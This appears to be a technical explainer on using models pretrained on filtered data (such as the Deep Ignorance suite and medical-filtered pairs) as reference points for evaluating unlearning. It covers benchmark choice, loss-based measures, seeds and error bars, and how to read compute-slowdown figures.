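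A comparison meant to show what the web text alone taught should use two base models. The multiple-choice score falls from 38.25% for the unfiltered base model to 33.29% for the strongly filtered one, and the cloze score falls from 36.06% to 25.65%. Comparing the unfiltered base model with the unfiltered annealed model isolates the effect of annealing, which added 4.7 points on multiple choice and only 0.3 on cloze. The annealing mix included many instruction examples with multiple-choice questions, so most of the multiple-choice gain may come from skill at the format rather than new knowledge of biology.

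A filtered and an unfiltered model form a matched pair only if they come from the same training stage. The strongly filtered base model scores almost 14 points higher on LAMBADA than the annealed unfiltered model because it skipped annealing. A reader could easily mistake this difference for an effect of filtering, because EleutherAI reports every model's score as a difference from the annealed unfiltered model.

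The suite has no model with a filtered base and unfiltered annealing, or with an unfiltered base and filtered annealing, so it can't show how much of the biology a model learns in the final stage. A group could fill this gap by annealing one of the released bases.

### Testing an unlearning method on the suite

A researcher with a new unlearning method can apply it to the unfiltered model and use the strong-filter model as the reference. The method needs examples of what to forget, and researchers can request access to a collection of 24,453 biology papers from the creators of WMDP. These papers are not the documents that the filter removed from the reference model's training data, so even a perfect method might not match the reference exactly.

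The target scores are those of the reference model, 35.37% on multiple choice and 24.44% on cloze. In the suite's own models, circuit breaking with LAT brought the unfiltered model to 24.44% on cloze, matching the reference, but to 27.42% on multiple choice, about eight points below it. Lack of the filtered text can't explain a score below the reference's, so circuit breaking must also have disrupted the model's ability to use other knowledge or to answer questions of this kind. Without the reference for comparison, the low score would look like excellent unlearning. Circuit breaking without LAT lowered the multiple-choice score too far (29.49%) and the cloze score not far enough (29.09%).

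Another test can show this difference without any fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract and almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. After they added circuit breaking, the filtered models did badly even with the abstract. That is useful to a developer who wants a model to be unhelpful on the subject, but it is evidence against a claim that the method only removes knowledge, because a model that merely lacked the knowledge could still find the answer in the abstract.

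Test scores also discard most of what a model outputs. All the models in the suite use the same vocabulary, so a researcher can compare their full predictions for the next token. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) does this for models that handle images and text, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of predicted probabilities P and Q, with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

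JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they do not overlap at all. To interpret a value such as 0.05, a researcher can also measure the divergence between the unfiltered model and the reference, and between two differently filtered models. If the unlearned model is as close to the reference as another filtered model is, a researcher can hardly use the suite to show a closer match.

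The same study also compares internal activity, which is less suitable here because two networks pretrained separately can store the same knowledge in different ways and so differ internally for reasons unrelated to unlearning. The study also warns that a model trained only on the retained data is "not a gold-standard oracle", partly because other models trained on the same data could be just as valid.

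A full comparison also measures how quickly each model relearns, at whichever learning rate is fastest for that model, as Rathi and Radford did in their own experiments. Few researchers seem to have used the suite to test unlearning so far. O'Brien and colleagues did not focus on unlearning, and recommend comparing unlearning algorithms with filtering as future work. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested the unfiltered and strong-filter models and argue that the difference in how fast they relearn need not reflect missing knowledge. If they are right, the relearning gap between these two models is a less reliable standard for comparison than it looks, and a claim that knowledge has been removed should rest on several kinds of attack as well as on the scores before fine-tuning.

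### Where the suite falls short

The filters in Deep Ignorance targeted only biology, so researchers can't use its filtered models as references for testing the unlearning of cyberattack skills or private information. The models were pretrained on English web pages and work only in English. They can process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or a few pages of text.

None of the models had formal instruction tuning. They don't reliably follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so EleutherAI recommends structured tests.

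The models are also weak for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. The unfiltered model therefore has little knowledge for an unlearning method to remove. On robust multiple choice, it scores only 7.6 points above the reference. A method that closed half of that gap would score 3.8 points from each model, which is less than two standard errors and hard to distinguish from either success or failure. The gap is larger on the cloze test, at 11.9 points, so that test is better for comparing methods.

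### Other filtered models

Several other developers have trained models on filtered data, but each release lacks something needed for a comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 3 are much more capable open models whose developers report filtering harmful content out of the pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, developers who report such filtering do not describe how they did it, how much they removed or what effect it had. Outsiders can't work out the effect either without an unfiltered version of the same model, because a low score on hazardous biology could come from the filter, later safety training or a general weakness in biology.

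Maini and colleagues trained language models on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful content. These models have unfiltered baselines, but the filter did not specifically target hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which need no special knowledge. If so, these models may be useful for research on behaviour, but they are the wrong reference models for missing knowledge.

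In biology, two well-known models were trained on filtered data. ESM3-open, a protein model, had a large set of viral proteins removed from its data, and Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and related organisms). Neither has an unfiltered version to download for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, note that the effect of filtering is known for ESM3-open but not for Evo 2. ESM3-open's developers measured it and found much worse predictions for viral proteins and little change for others. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering, so its improvement after fine-tuning can't show how much of the lost ability has come back.

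These releases don't include a series of filtered and unfiltered models at different sizes. Maiwald and colleagues trained such a series of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, but chose not to release the weights.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained filtered and unfiltered language models at four sizes between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. They used medicine as the proxy domain, and their document filter removed the most medical fifth of the training text. The paper offers its code, which at this scale is nearly as useful as weights because the models take so little compute to train. The results don't directly answer whether unlearning matches filtering, because the unlearning method RMU was applied only to the filtered model. A group that reran the code could easily apply RMU to the unfiltered model as well.

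### Whether sharing these models helps

O'Brien and colleagues saw little risk in releasing their models because the models are weaker than open ones that anyone could already download, and the tests and data concern a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They also argue that outside researchers badly need such models. Private companies have the compute and expertise to study pretraining, but competition and the threat of copyright lawsuits discourage them from revealing their methods. O'Brien and colleagues invited others to look for conditions under which filtering works less well than in their experiments. Rosati and colleagues have since done so, which required the models' weights.

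Maiwald and colleagues, by contrast, withheld the weights of their protein models, along with the filtered and removed data and the fine-tuning code. They found that fine-tuning needed few resources to restore what filtering had removed, and they consider this finding a possible information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. They published it because it shows the need for other safeguards, such as controls on access to models and data. Specialised biological models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, so there is more reason for caution with them than with a weak general language model. But because the weights are withheld, other researchers can't check the results on the same models or use those models as references.

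These decisions are compatible because the risk depends mostly on the unfiltered model in each pair. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model is safe to share because it contains so little knowledge, which is also its main weakness as a test bed. A pair that resembled a frontier model would be far more informative, but its unfiltered model might be too dangerous to publish. In that case, a developer could give approved evaluators access to both models without releasing either.

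Kyle O'Brien has since become more critical of his own paper. In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone cannot make an open model safe, since an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. The paper had reported both weaknesses, but he worried that it had made filtering look too good and that companies might treat it as a complete solution. In 2025 he had thought that a model that had to be given dangerous information would be little help to someone who could already find it. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents helped him with his own experiments.

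These doubts about filtering as a defence matter much less when a filtered model is used as a standard of comparison, because it then only has to lack the knowledge at the start. It can be easy to teach, as long as the evaluator measures how much teaching it needs.

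## Designing a small reference model that gives a usable signal

Training two 1-billion-parameter models costs a few hundred dollars in chip time, so the harder problem is getting a measurable difference between them. If the unfiltered model has learned almost nothing about the forget domain, the two models will score alike however good the filter is.

### The smallest useful size

Rathi and Radford used medical benchmarks only for their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters. When they tried smaller models, even the unfiltered ones scored too low to show whether the filter had worked.

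The unfiltered model has to score far enough above chance for a drop to be detectable. On a four-choice test with 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models scoring near 25% is about 1.9 points. Removing knowledge can at most lower the score to chance, so if the unfiltered model scores below about 29%, even a perfect filter produces a gap of less than two standard errors. To detect an unlearning method that removes half the knowledge, the unfiltered model has to score at least about 33%.

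O'Brien and colleagues aimed for 50% on WMDP-Bio, little more than the 46% a model gets by always picking the longest answer. Shown only the answer options, the three larger models scored between 50.1% and 54.7%. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, scored slightly higher without the questions than the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model did with them (52.8%). Llama 3.3 had probably not memorised the test, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

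The 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly also distort comparisons within a pair. On these questions the unfiltered model scored 73.3% and the strongly filtered one 49.1%, a gap of 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the other 868. Including the 405 makes the filtered model look more knowledgeable and the filter look more effective. The wide gap suggests that knowing some biology helps a model rule out implausible options, so a question that models can answer without seeing it may still test knowledge.

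Shortcuts are a particular danger with small models, which could learn to prefer long answers well before they learn any virology. An easy safeguard is to run every test with and without the questions, and to count only the improvement in score when the questions are included.

### Choosing the forget domain

A proxy domain for a small pair must be one that a small model can learn from ordinary web text. It also needs existing tests and a closely related subject that the model should keep, so that researchers can check whether the filter removes too much. Medicine meets these requirements, with biology as the related subject, and Glarou and Jaggi chose it for much the same reasons.

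Medicine is also common in training data. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of their training documents as medical, while the narrowest Deep Ignorance filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. A small model may see too little text on a rare subject to learn it. Very small models can also learn a foreign language, such as the Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but a language is a worse stand-in than medicine for specialised factual knowledge.

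The domain needs a written definition. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in their medical tests. It includes diagnosis, treatment, physiology, virology and immunology, but excludes psychiatry, public health, epidemiology and pregnancy. This gives a clear signal, because the filter removes what the tests cover. But the reference model lacks medical knowledge only under this definition, and its training data may still include a good deal about epidemics and childbirth. Anyone who uses the model as a standard should state the definition along with the result.

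### Choosing the measure

Multiple-choice accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the least suitable for small models because it requires skill at the format as well as knowledge. Instruction tuning on 122,000 examples raised the accuracy of Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models from 23% to 66% on held-out questions like those in the tuning data. Without this tuning, the medical scores would have shown mainly that the models could not handle the format.

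Cloze scoring avoids the problem because the model never sees the options side by side. Rathi and Radford used it on models without instruction tuning and found the same pattern as with multiple choice. Some questions don't work in this form, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option, and O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 from WMDP-Bio. Cloze accuracy is still a count of right answers, so it can stay near chance while a model is learning.

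Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer from 4% to 20%, while a wrong answer stays at 30%. The model still gets the question wrong and its accuracy does not change, but its loss on the right answer falls from 3.2 to 1.6. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used this loss as their measure on the tests:

answer loss = −log p(correct answer | question)

In their models with 113 million parameters, filtering raised the normalised answer loss by 1.39 on medical questions, 0.49 on biology questions and 0.03 on other subjects. Some of the medical questions came from benchmarks that had given Rathi and Radford no usable signal in models below 1.8 billion parameters. Changing the measure to answer loss thus made the tests usable in models one sixteenth of that size.

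Answer loss can mislead in another way. A model that has read little medicine finds all medical words improbable, including those in the wrong answers, so its loss on the right answer can rise even if it can still tell right from wrong. Subtracting one loss from the other removes much of this effect:

answer margin = average loss on the wrong answers − loss on the correct answer

If the options are similar in length and style, a model that knows nothing relevant should have a margin near zero, even when the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Measuring the margin is essentially cloze scoring without the final step of counting right and wrong answers.

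Measuring loss on ordinary text from the forget domain requires no test questions and is very sensitive. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted chosen passages into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and compared them with models trained without the passages. An 8-billion-parameter model had measurably lower loss on a Wikipedia passage after seeing it four times. A test of verbatim recall showed differences only at 16 or more repetitions.

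But text loss measures useful knowledge less directly than the other measures do, since a filtered model may do badly on medical papers partly because it was never trained on their jargon. The test text also has to be clean. Rathi and Radford used an AI model to remove non-medical documents from their medical set and medical documents from the rest, then removed unrelated tokens. Glarou and Jaggi note that if the filter's classifier also chooses the test documents, the test may miss the same material the filter missed, so they also used outside sources, such as papers from the medical database PubMed.

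Free-text answers are closest to real use, but they require a fluent model and a reliable judge. Rathi and Radford graded them only at 1.8 billion parameters, after chat training and with another AI model as the judge. Automatic scores based on shared wording need fewer resources but can be badly wrong. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model that correctly names J.K. Rowling as the author of Harry Potter in a short sentence scores lower than one that copies the wording of the expected answer but names someone else.

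### Training data and length

The choice of web text can decide whether a small pair of models gives a usable signal. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the large web corpus FineWeb selected for educational value. In early experiments with ordinary FineWeb, even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the medical tests. O'Brien and colleagues used general web text for most of their training, but added more scientific papers to the annealing data to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score. Either choice makes the training data less typical of a commercial model's, which is a reasonable trade-off for a measurable effect.

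Training both models on the same number of tokens keeps their compute equal, but the filtered model then sees more of the text that the filter retains. If the filter removes 20% of a 20-billion-token dataset, the unfiltered model trains on 16 billion tokens of retained text and the filtered model trains on 20 billion. This may be why the loss on retained text was 0.02 to 0.03 lower for Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models than for their unfiltered ones. Training the filtered model on 16 billion tokens would equalise the retained text, but it would also shorten the run and change the learning-rate schedule. Matching total tokens is simpler, and is fine as long as researchers don't attribute the small gain to the absence of hazardous knowledge.

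The text that replaces the filtered documents also matters. For one of their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with ones that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. If a group replaces medical papers with random web pages, its filtered model will also have been trained on less science, and that will account for part of any gap in biology between it and the unfiltered model.

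The filtered Deep Ignorance models needed repeated text, but a small run can avoid it by drawing new documents from a larger corpus. This is safer because earlier work cited by Wei and colleagues found that performance can drop significantly when more than 3% of the training data is repeated.

Filtering also has to start with the first batch. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of training, it was about ten times less effective.

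For a fixed compute budget, compute-optimal training usually gives more signal than training a smaller model for longer. The compute that trains a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens could also train a 1-billion-parameter model on 65 billion, but the larger model should reach a lower loss. Training a smaller model for longer makes sense when the pair has to resemble a heavily trained commercial model, or when the evaluator plans many fine-tuning attacks, which take less compute on a smaller model. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, so a university group can do runs of this length.

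### Seeds and error bars

Glarou and Jaggi repeated their main fine-tuning attacks with three seeds but pretrained each model only once. Their error bars therefore show how much the attack results vary, but not how much pretraining runs vary. This omission hardly matters for a gap of 1.39 in answer loss, but it could matter a great deal for the differences of a few hundredths in general loss between their methods.

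With k pretraining runs of each model and a standard deviation of s between runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

s × √(2/k)

With so few runs, s is uncertain, and a t-test allows for this. To be significant at the 5% level, a difference must exceed about 4.3s with two runs per model, 2.3s with three and 1.5s with five. Adding a third run therefore lowers the threshold much more than adding a fourth or fifth.

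Repeated runs also give a better target for unlearning, because they show how much reference models naturally differ from each other.

### Adding the knowledge by fine-tuning

The kind of reference that takes the least compute needs no pretraining. *PreUnlearn* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks such as WMDP, which target knowledge a model learned in pretraining, from benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE, in which researchers first add knowledge by fine-tuning and then try to remove part of it. TOFU has 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. If a method has to remove knowledge about 20 of them, the reference is a copy of the open model fine-tuned on the other 180. Miao and colleagues explain that the original open model would not be a suitable reference because learning about the 180 authors also changes how a model responds to questions about authors it has never seen.

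This saves nearly all the compute. If each question and answer takes 100 tokens and training makes five passes, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on TOFU takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or a few minutes on one H100. It also avoids several of the problems above. The forget set is known exactly, so there are no filtering errors. The model is large enough to answer questions properly, and each run is short enough to repeat with dozens of seeds.

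A fine-tuned reference is the right standard for some claims. Miao and colleagues argue that deletion requests usually concern private data that a company used to fine-tune an open model, since pretraining data are mostly public. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records and one patient withdraws consent, the correct comparison is a model fine-tuned without that patient's records.

For hazardous knowledge from pretraining, it is a questionable substitute. Fine-tuning adds a small, separate set of facts at the very end, and the model's earlier parameters, which lacked those facts, are close by. Knowledge from pretraining builds up alongside everything else and may share much of the network with knowledge that should stay. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, turn this into a formal result. Let γ be the amount by which a model's score on the target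 knowledge has to fall. For pretrained knowledge, they prove that the score on other knowledge must fall by at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants, and their assumptions ensure that the result is positive. For fine-tuned knowledge the minimum is zero, because restoring the old parameters removes it without harming what the model knew before. That half of the result is true almost by definition, and a practical unlearning method doesn't get the old parameters. The other half depends entirely on the assumptions, so the experiments are more persuasive.

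Chew and colleagues compared real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, in two models that handle images and text. They added the invented items by fine-tuning, then unlearned both kinds of knowledge with the same method and settings. Performance on the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that people added by fine-tuning were also easier to remove from a text model with 7 billion parameters than people the model knew from pretraining. Deeb and Roger's comparison, described earlier, also agrees.

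Whether fine-tuned or pretrained knowledge is easier to remove may depend on the method. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) tested basic unlearning methods and knowledge editing, which changes specific facts in a network. Unlearning seemed to work better on fine-tuned knowledge, and editing on pretrained knowledge. But the two kinds of knowledge came from different datasets, so this is weak evidence.

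None of these experiments adds the same facts at different times and then tries to remove them. Wei and colleagues varied the timing but did not test unlearning. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters in which the inserted text appeared during only part of pretraining. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised it better than if it had been spread over the whole run. Timing therefore affects how well a model memorises the same text. Applying one unlearning method to the late-insertion model and to the model with insertions throughout would be a cleaner test than any of the experiments above.

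Even among fine-tuned models, the way facts are presented in training affects how easily they can be unlearned. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that knowledge learned from several paraphrases was easier to unlearn, while a single fact was hard to remove from a longer passage. Changing the presentation can therefore make a benchmark easier or harder without changing its facts. *SoK* (2025) adds that models easily forget recently fine-tuned material during any further training. Some of the apparent unlearning may therefore be ordinary forgetting. Researchers can check this by training another copy of the fine-tuned model on unrelated text for the same number of steps and measuring how much it forgets.

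Fine-tuned references probably make standard unlearning methods look better than they are. A method that fails on TOFU is unlikely to succeed on knowledge from pretraining, so the benchmark is a good way to reject methods without using much compute. Success on TOFU still has to be repeated on a pretrained pair.

Wei and colleagues' main models are a compromise. The team inserted invented biographies, book passages and test questions throughout pretraining, up to 256 times each, and removed 7,540 documents that already contained matching text. The model trained without the insertions is a reference with an exactly known forget set, and both models are public. However, that forget set consists of separate facts and passages rather than a whole connected subject.

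### A specification for a 1-billion-parameter pair

The following design is for a group that wants to test unlearning or filtering on a connected subject. It largely follows the setup that Glarou and Jaggi adapted from Rathi and Radford, so the group can check its first results against two published studies.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 1.03 billion parameters, 26 layers, width 1,664, 16 attention heads, 2,048-token context |
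| Training text | FineWeb-Edu, without documents that contain test questions |
| Forget domain | Medicine, with a written definition |
| Nearest retain domain | Biology |
| Filter | Remove the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and replace them with new non-medical ones |
| Training length | 20.6 billion tokens, or about 63,000 steps of 327,680 tokens |
| Runs | Three unfiltered and three filtered, with different seeds |
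| Main measures | Answer margin on medical questions and loss on PubMed papers |
| Checks on retained knowledge | The same two measures for biology and for general subjects |
| Accuracy | Report only if the questions add at least 8 points to the unfiltered model's score |

The six runs cost roughly $1,500 to $4,000 in chip time. The filter can be simple. Glarou and Jaggi had an AI model label 50,000 documents, then trained a basic classifier on numerical summaries of the text. They also labelled 300 documents by hand to check the AI model's labels. Any group that writes its own definition of the domain should do the same.

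It makes sense to test the whole pipeline at 113 million parameters, which takes about 1% of the compute, and then train one pair at full size before training the other seeds. In Glarou and Jaggi's models of this size, document filtering raised the answer loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on general subjects. If the medical increase in a new pair is far smaller, the filter is probably missing a lot of medical text. If the biology increase is nearly as large as the medical one, the filter is removing too much.

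Document filtering gives a fairly lenient reference. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens, so more than half of all documents would pass their document filter with some medical content. A seventh run with token filtering, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder, can show how much this matters. Glarou and Jaggi found that, at this model size, token filtering raised the medical answer loss by 3.04, more than twice as much as document filtering, and the biology loss by 1.01. Part of the increase may only mean that the model never learned to produce medical words, so the answer margin is the better measure here.

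To test unlearning, researchers should apply each method to all three unfiltered models and tune its settings separately. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with another method at the same learning rate and found that RMU did clearly better at 0.00001 but much worse at 0.00005. The final test should use questions and documents that were not used in the unlearning or the tuning, since a method may suppress only the examples it was given.

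The pair can also include an exact forget set with almost no extra compute. Before training, researchers add a few thousand invented biographies to the unfiltered models' data, repeated a known number of times, and leave them out of the filtered models' data. Wei and colleagues' insertions made up 0.08% of the tokens in their smaller training set and did not reduce general ability. If an unlearned model matches the reference on the biographies but not on medicine, the unlearning method can remove isolated facts but not a connected subject.

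## Measuring how the effect of filtering changes with model size

A single matched pair shows a filter's effect at only one model size. To find out whether the effect grows in larger models, researchers train pairs at several sizes with the same filter and compare the results. This section covers the comparison before any fine-tuning.

### Designing the series

Everything except model size should follow a fixed rule, or the trend may come from something else. Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each with compute-optimal training. They kept the ratio of width to depth constant, used the same batch size throughout, and set the learning rates with a method that transfers settings from small models to large ones. Setting the learning rates this way matters because a badly tuned large model would distort the trend. They first tried a newer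 optimiser, Muon, but dropped it because their larger models were undertrained.

The table applies the 6PD rule to their sizes, with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of the smallest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 1.2 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 13 |
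| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 73 |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 285 |
| 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 870 |

One series of six models costs about $1,150 in chip time at 41% MFU and $2.95 an hour, and the largest model accounts for 70% of the total.

Rathi and Radford trained four such series. One was unfiltered, one had document filtering, and two had different forms of token filtering, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model reads medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal, described earlier, replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from seeing them. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

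Token filtering needs a label for every token, and these labels have to be created. Rathi and Radford did this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They used one built for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and had AI models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, of which there were 600. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".

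Labelling the whole corpus this way would have been far too expensive, so they trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text in both directions because a word like "virus" can be medical or computing vocabulary, depending on the words around it. On web documents, it reached an F1 score of 0.894 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of medical tokens that the classifier caught with the share of flagged tokens that were medical.

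Rathi and Radford compared document and token filtering at 521 million parameters, varying the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering did less damage to the model's performance on biology. This is probably because only about half the tokens in the documents removed by document filtering were medical, so it also discarded a lot of useful text.

### Reading the slowdown off the unfiltered curve

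A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret because lowering the loss by 0.1 takes little compute for a weak model and a great deal for a strong one. Effective compute slowdown instead divides the compute used to train a filtered model by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the forget domain.

1. Measure the medical loss of every unfiltered model and plot it against training compute, with both axes logarithmic.
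2. Join neighbouring points with straight lines.
3. Take a filtered model that used compute C_f and has medical loss L_f, and find where the unfiltered curve has the same loss.
4. Read off the compute at that point, C_b. The slowdown is C_f ÷ C_b.

If L_f lies between the losses L₁ and L₂ of two unfiltered models with compute C₁ and C₂, then

log C_b = log C₁ + (log C₂ − log C₁) × (log L₁ − log L_f) ÷ (log L₁ − log L₂)

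Suppose, with invented losses, that the medical loss is 3.40 for the unfiltered 224-million-parameter model, 3.10 for the unfiltered 521-million-parameter model, and 3.26 for the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model. The formula then gives a C_b of 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Dividing the filtered model's training compute, 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, by C_b gives a slowdown of 30.

Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of about 30 for document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters and over 7,000 for token removal. Both kinds of filtering had larger slowdowns in larger models. (Their appendix defines the ratio the other way up, as C_b ÷ C_f, so the slowdown is its inverse.)

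*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gets the curve another way, by fitting it to the loss of a single unfiltered model over the course of training. This needs no extra models and covers high losses, which every model passes through early on. But a large model partway through training has usually used more compute to reach a given loss than a small model trained to completion, so this method tends to give smaller slowdowns. Figures from the two methods therefore aren't directly comparable.

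### How far to trust the figure of 7,000

The 30-fold slowdown is well supported because it matches the filtered model to an unfiltered one of about 330 million parameters, which falls between two sizes in the series.

The larger figure, a slowdown of 7,000, puts C_b at about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, one eighth of the compute of the 61-million-parameter run. A compute-optimal model with that budget would have about 21 million parameters. The stated series has no unfiltered model that small, so interpolating within it can't give a slowdown above 870.

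In the appendix, Rathi and Radford describe interpolating along the curve but not extending it. Their table of model settings lists a 13-million-parameter model, and an unfiltered run at that size would have taken the curve low enough. But in the text, they start the pretraining series at 61 million parameters and mention a 13-million-parameter model only as a classifier. So either the curve includes a baseline that they left out of the text, or they extended the curve below the smallest model in that series.

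If they extended it, the result depends heavily on the slope they assumed. The slowdown would be about 2,500 if the real curve below 61 million parameters is twice as steep as the extended line, and about 56,000 if it is half as steep. Loss curves on a logarithmic plot are usually steeper at the low end, because they flatten as they approach the lowest achievable loss, so 7,000 is more likely to be too high than too low.

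A 13-million-parameter baseline would help less than it seems to. The parameter counts include the table that holds one vector for each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This table makes up nearly three quarters of the 61-million-parameter model and almost all of the 13-million-parameter one, which has only two very thin layers left to do the processing. There is little reason to expect such a small model to follow the same trend as the larger ones, and a single straight line would have to span a 22-fold gap in compute between it and the next size.

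The effect is large in either case, because a slowdown above 870 means that the token-filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model trained with 1/870 of its compute. I would therefore cite the slowdown as "more than 870" and treat 7,000 as a rough estimate. A group repeating the experiment can settle the figure by training a few unfiltered models between 15 and 50 million parameters, which takes minutes on one chip.

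The other problem is that loss on medical text partly measures familiarity with medical words, which even a tiny unfiltered model has. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss masking acts directly on the loss, which is also their score. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) deal with a similar problem by calibrating the loss after training. They fit one adjustment per token in the vocabulary, which corrects the token's overall probability without improving the model's use of context. Doing this for every model before computing slowdown would show how much of the 7,000 comes from word frequency alone.

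Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models in other ways. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. In free-text answers, the token-filtered models did much worse than the document-filtered one. They were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model according to the paper's text, and as little as a twentieth as often according to a figure caption. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. So token filtering removes more than document filtering, though these tests can't confirm a ratio of over 200 between the two.

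A filtered model can score at chance on the exams and still have learned a fair amount of medicine. The document-filtered model matches an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters on medical text, and even unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters scored too low on these exams to be useful.

### Why the gap can widen while the filtered model improves

Slowdown compares two models, so it can grow because the filtered model stays ignorant or because the unfiltered one gets better. The algebra makes this clear. Suppose the medical loss of unfiltered models follows a power law, a × C^(−α), and that of filtered models follows b × C^(−β). Setting the losses equal and solving for the slowdown S gives

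S = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

If α and β are equal, the slowdown from filtering is the same at every model size. If β is zero, filtered models do not improve at medicine as compute increases, and the slowdown grows in proportion to compute, so it would rise 870-fold over Rathi and Radford's range. If β is between zero and α, the slowdown grows even though the filtered models get better at medicine.

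Document filtering seems to be a case of the last kind. At 61 million parameters, the filtered model is unlikely to have been better at medical text than an unfiltered model of the same size. At 1.8 billion, it was as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million. Its absolute performance, which is what matters for a reference model, therefore improved considerably over the same range in which filtering became "more effective".

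Part of the improvement probably comes from medical text that the filter missed. Suppose 20% of the corpus is medical and the filter misses 5% of that. The 61-million-parameter model would then see 12 million medical tokens, and the 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained on 30 times as much text, would see 360 million. General science and better language skills would also help.

Roland and colleagues found the same widening gap in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and suggest that it comes from how unfiltered models improve with size. In their account, most of a small model's improvement on any subject comes from general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text. Larger models have already learned these features, so more of their further improvement comes from specialised material that only the unfiltered model sees. This explanation fits the algebra, though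 Roland and colleagues call it speculation.

The trend also depends on the unit. Glarou and Jaggi measured the increase in answer loss on medical questions at four sizes, and for document filtering it did not grow:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

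The token-filtering gap grows slowly with model size up to 521 million parameters. The jump after that can't be attributed to model size, because Glarou and Jaggi also removed a larger share of tokens for the largest model (20% instead of 15%).

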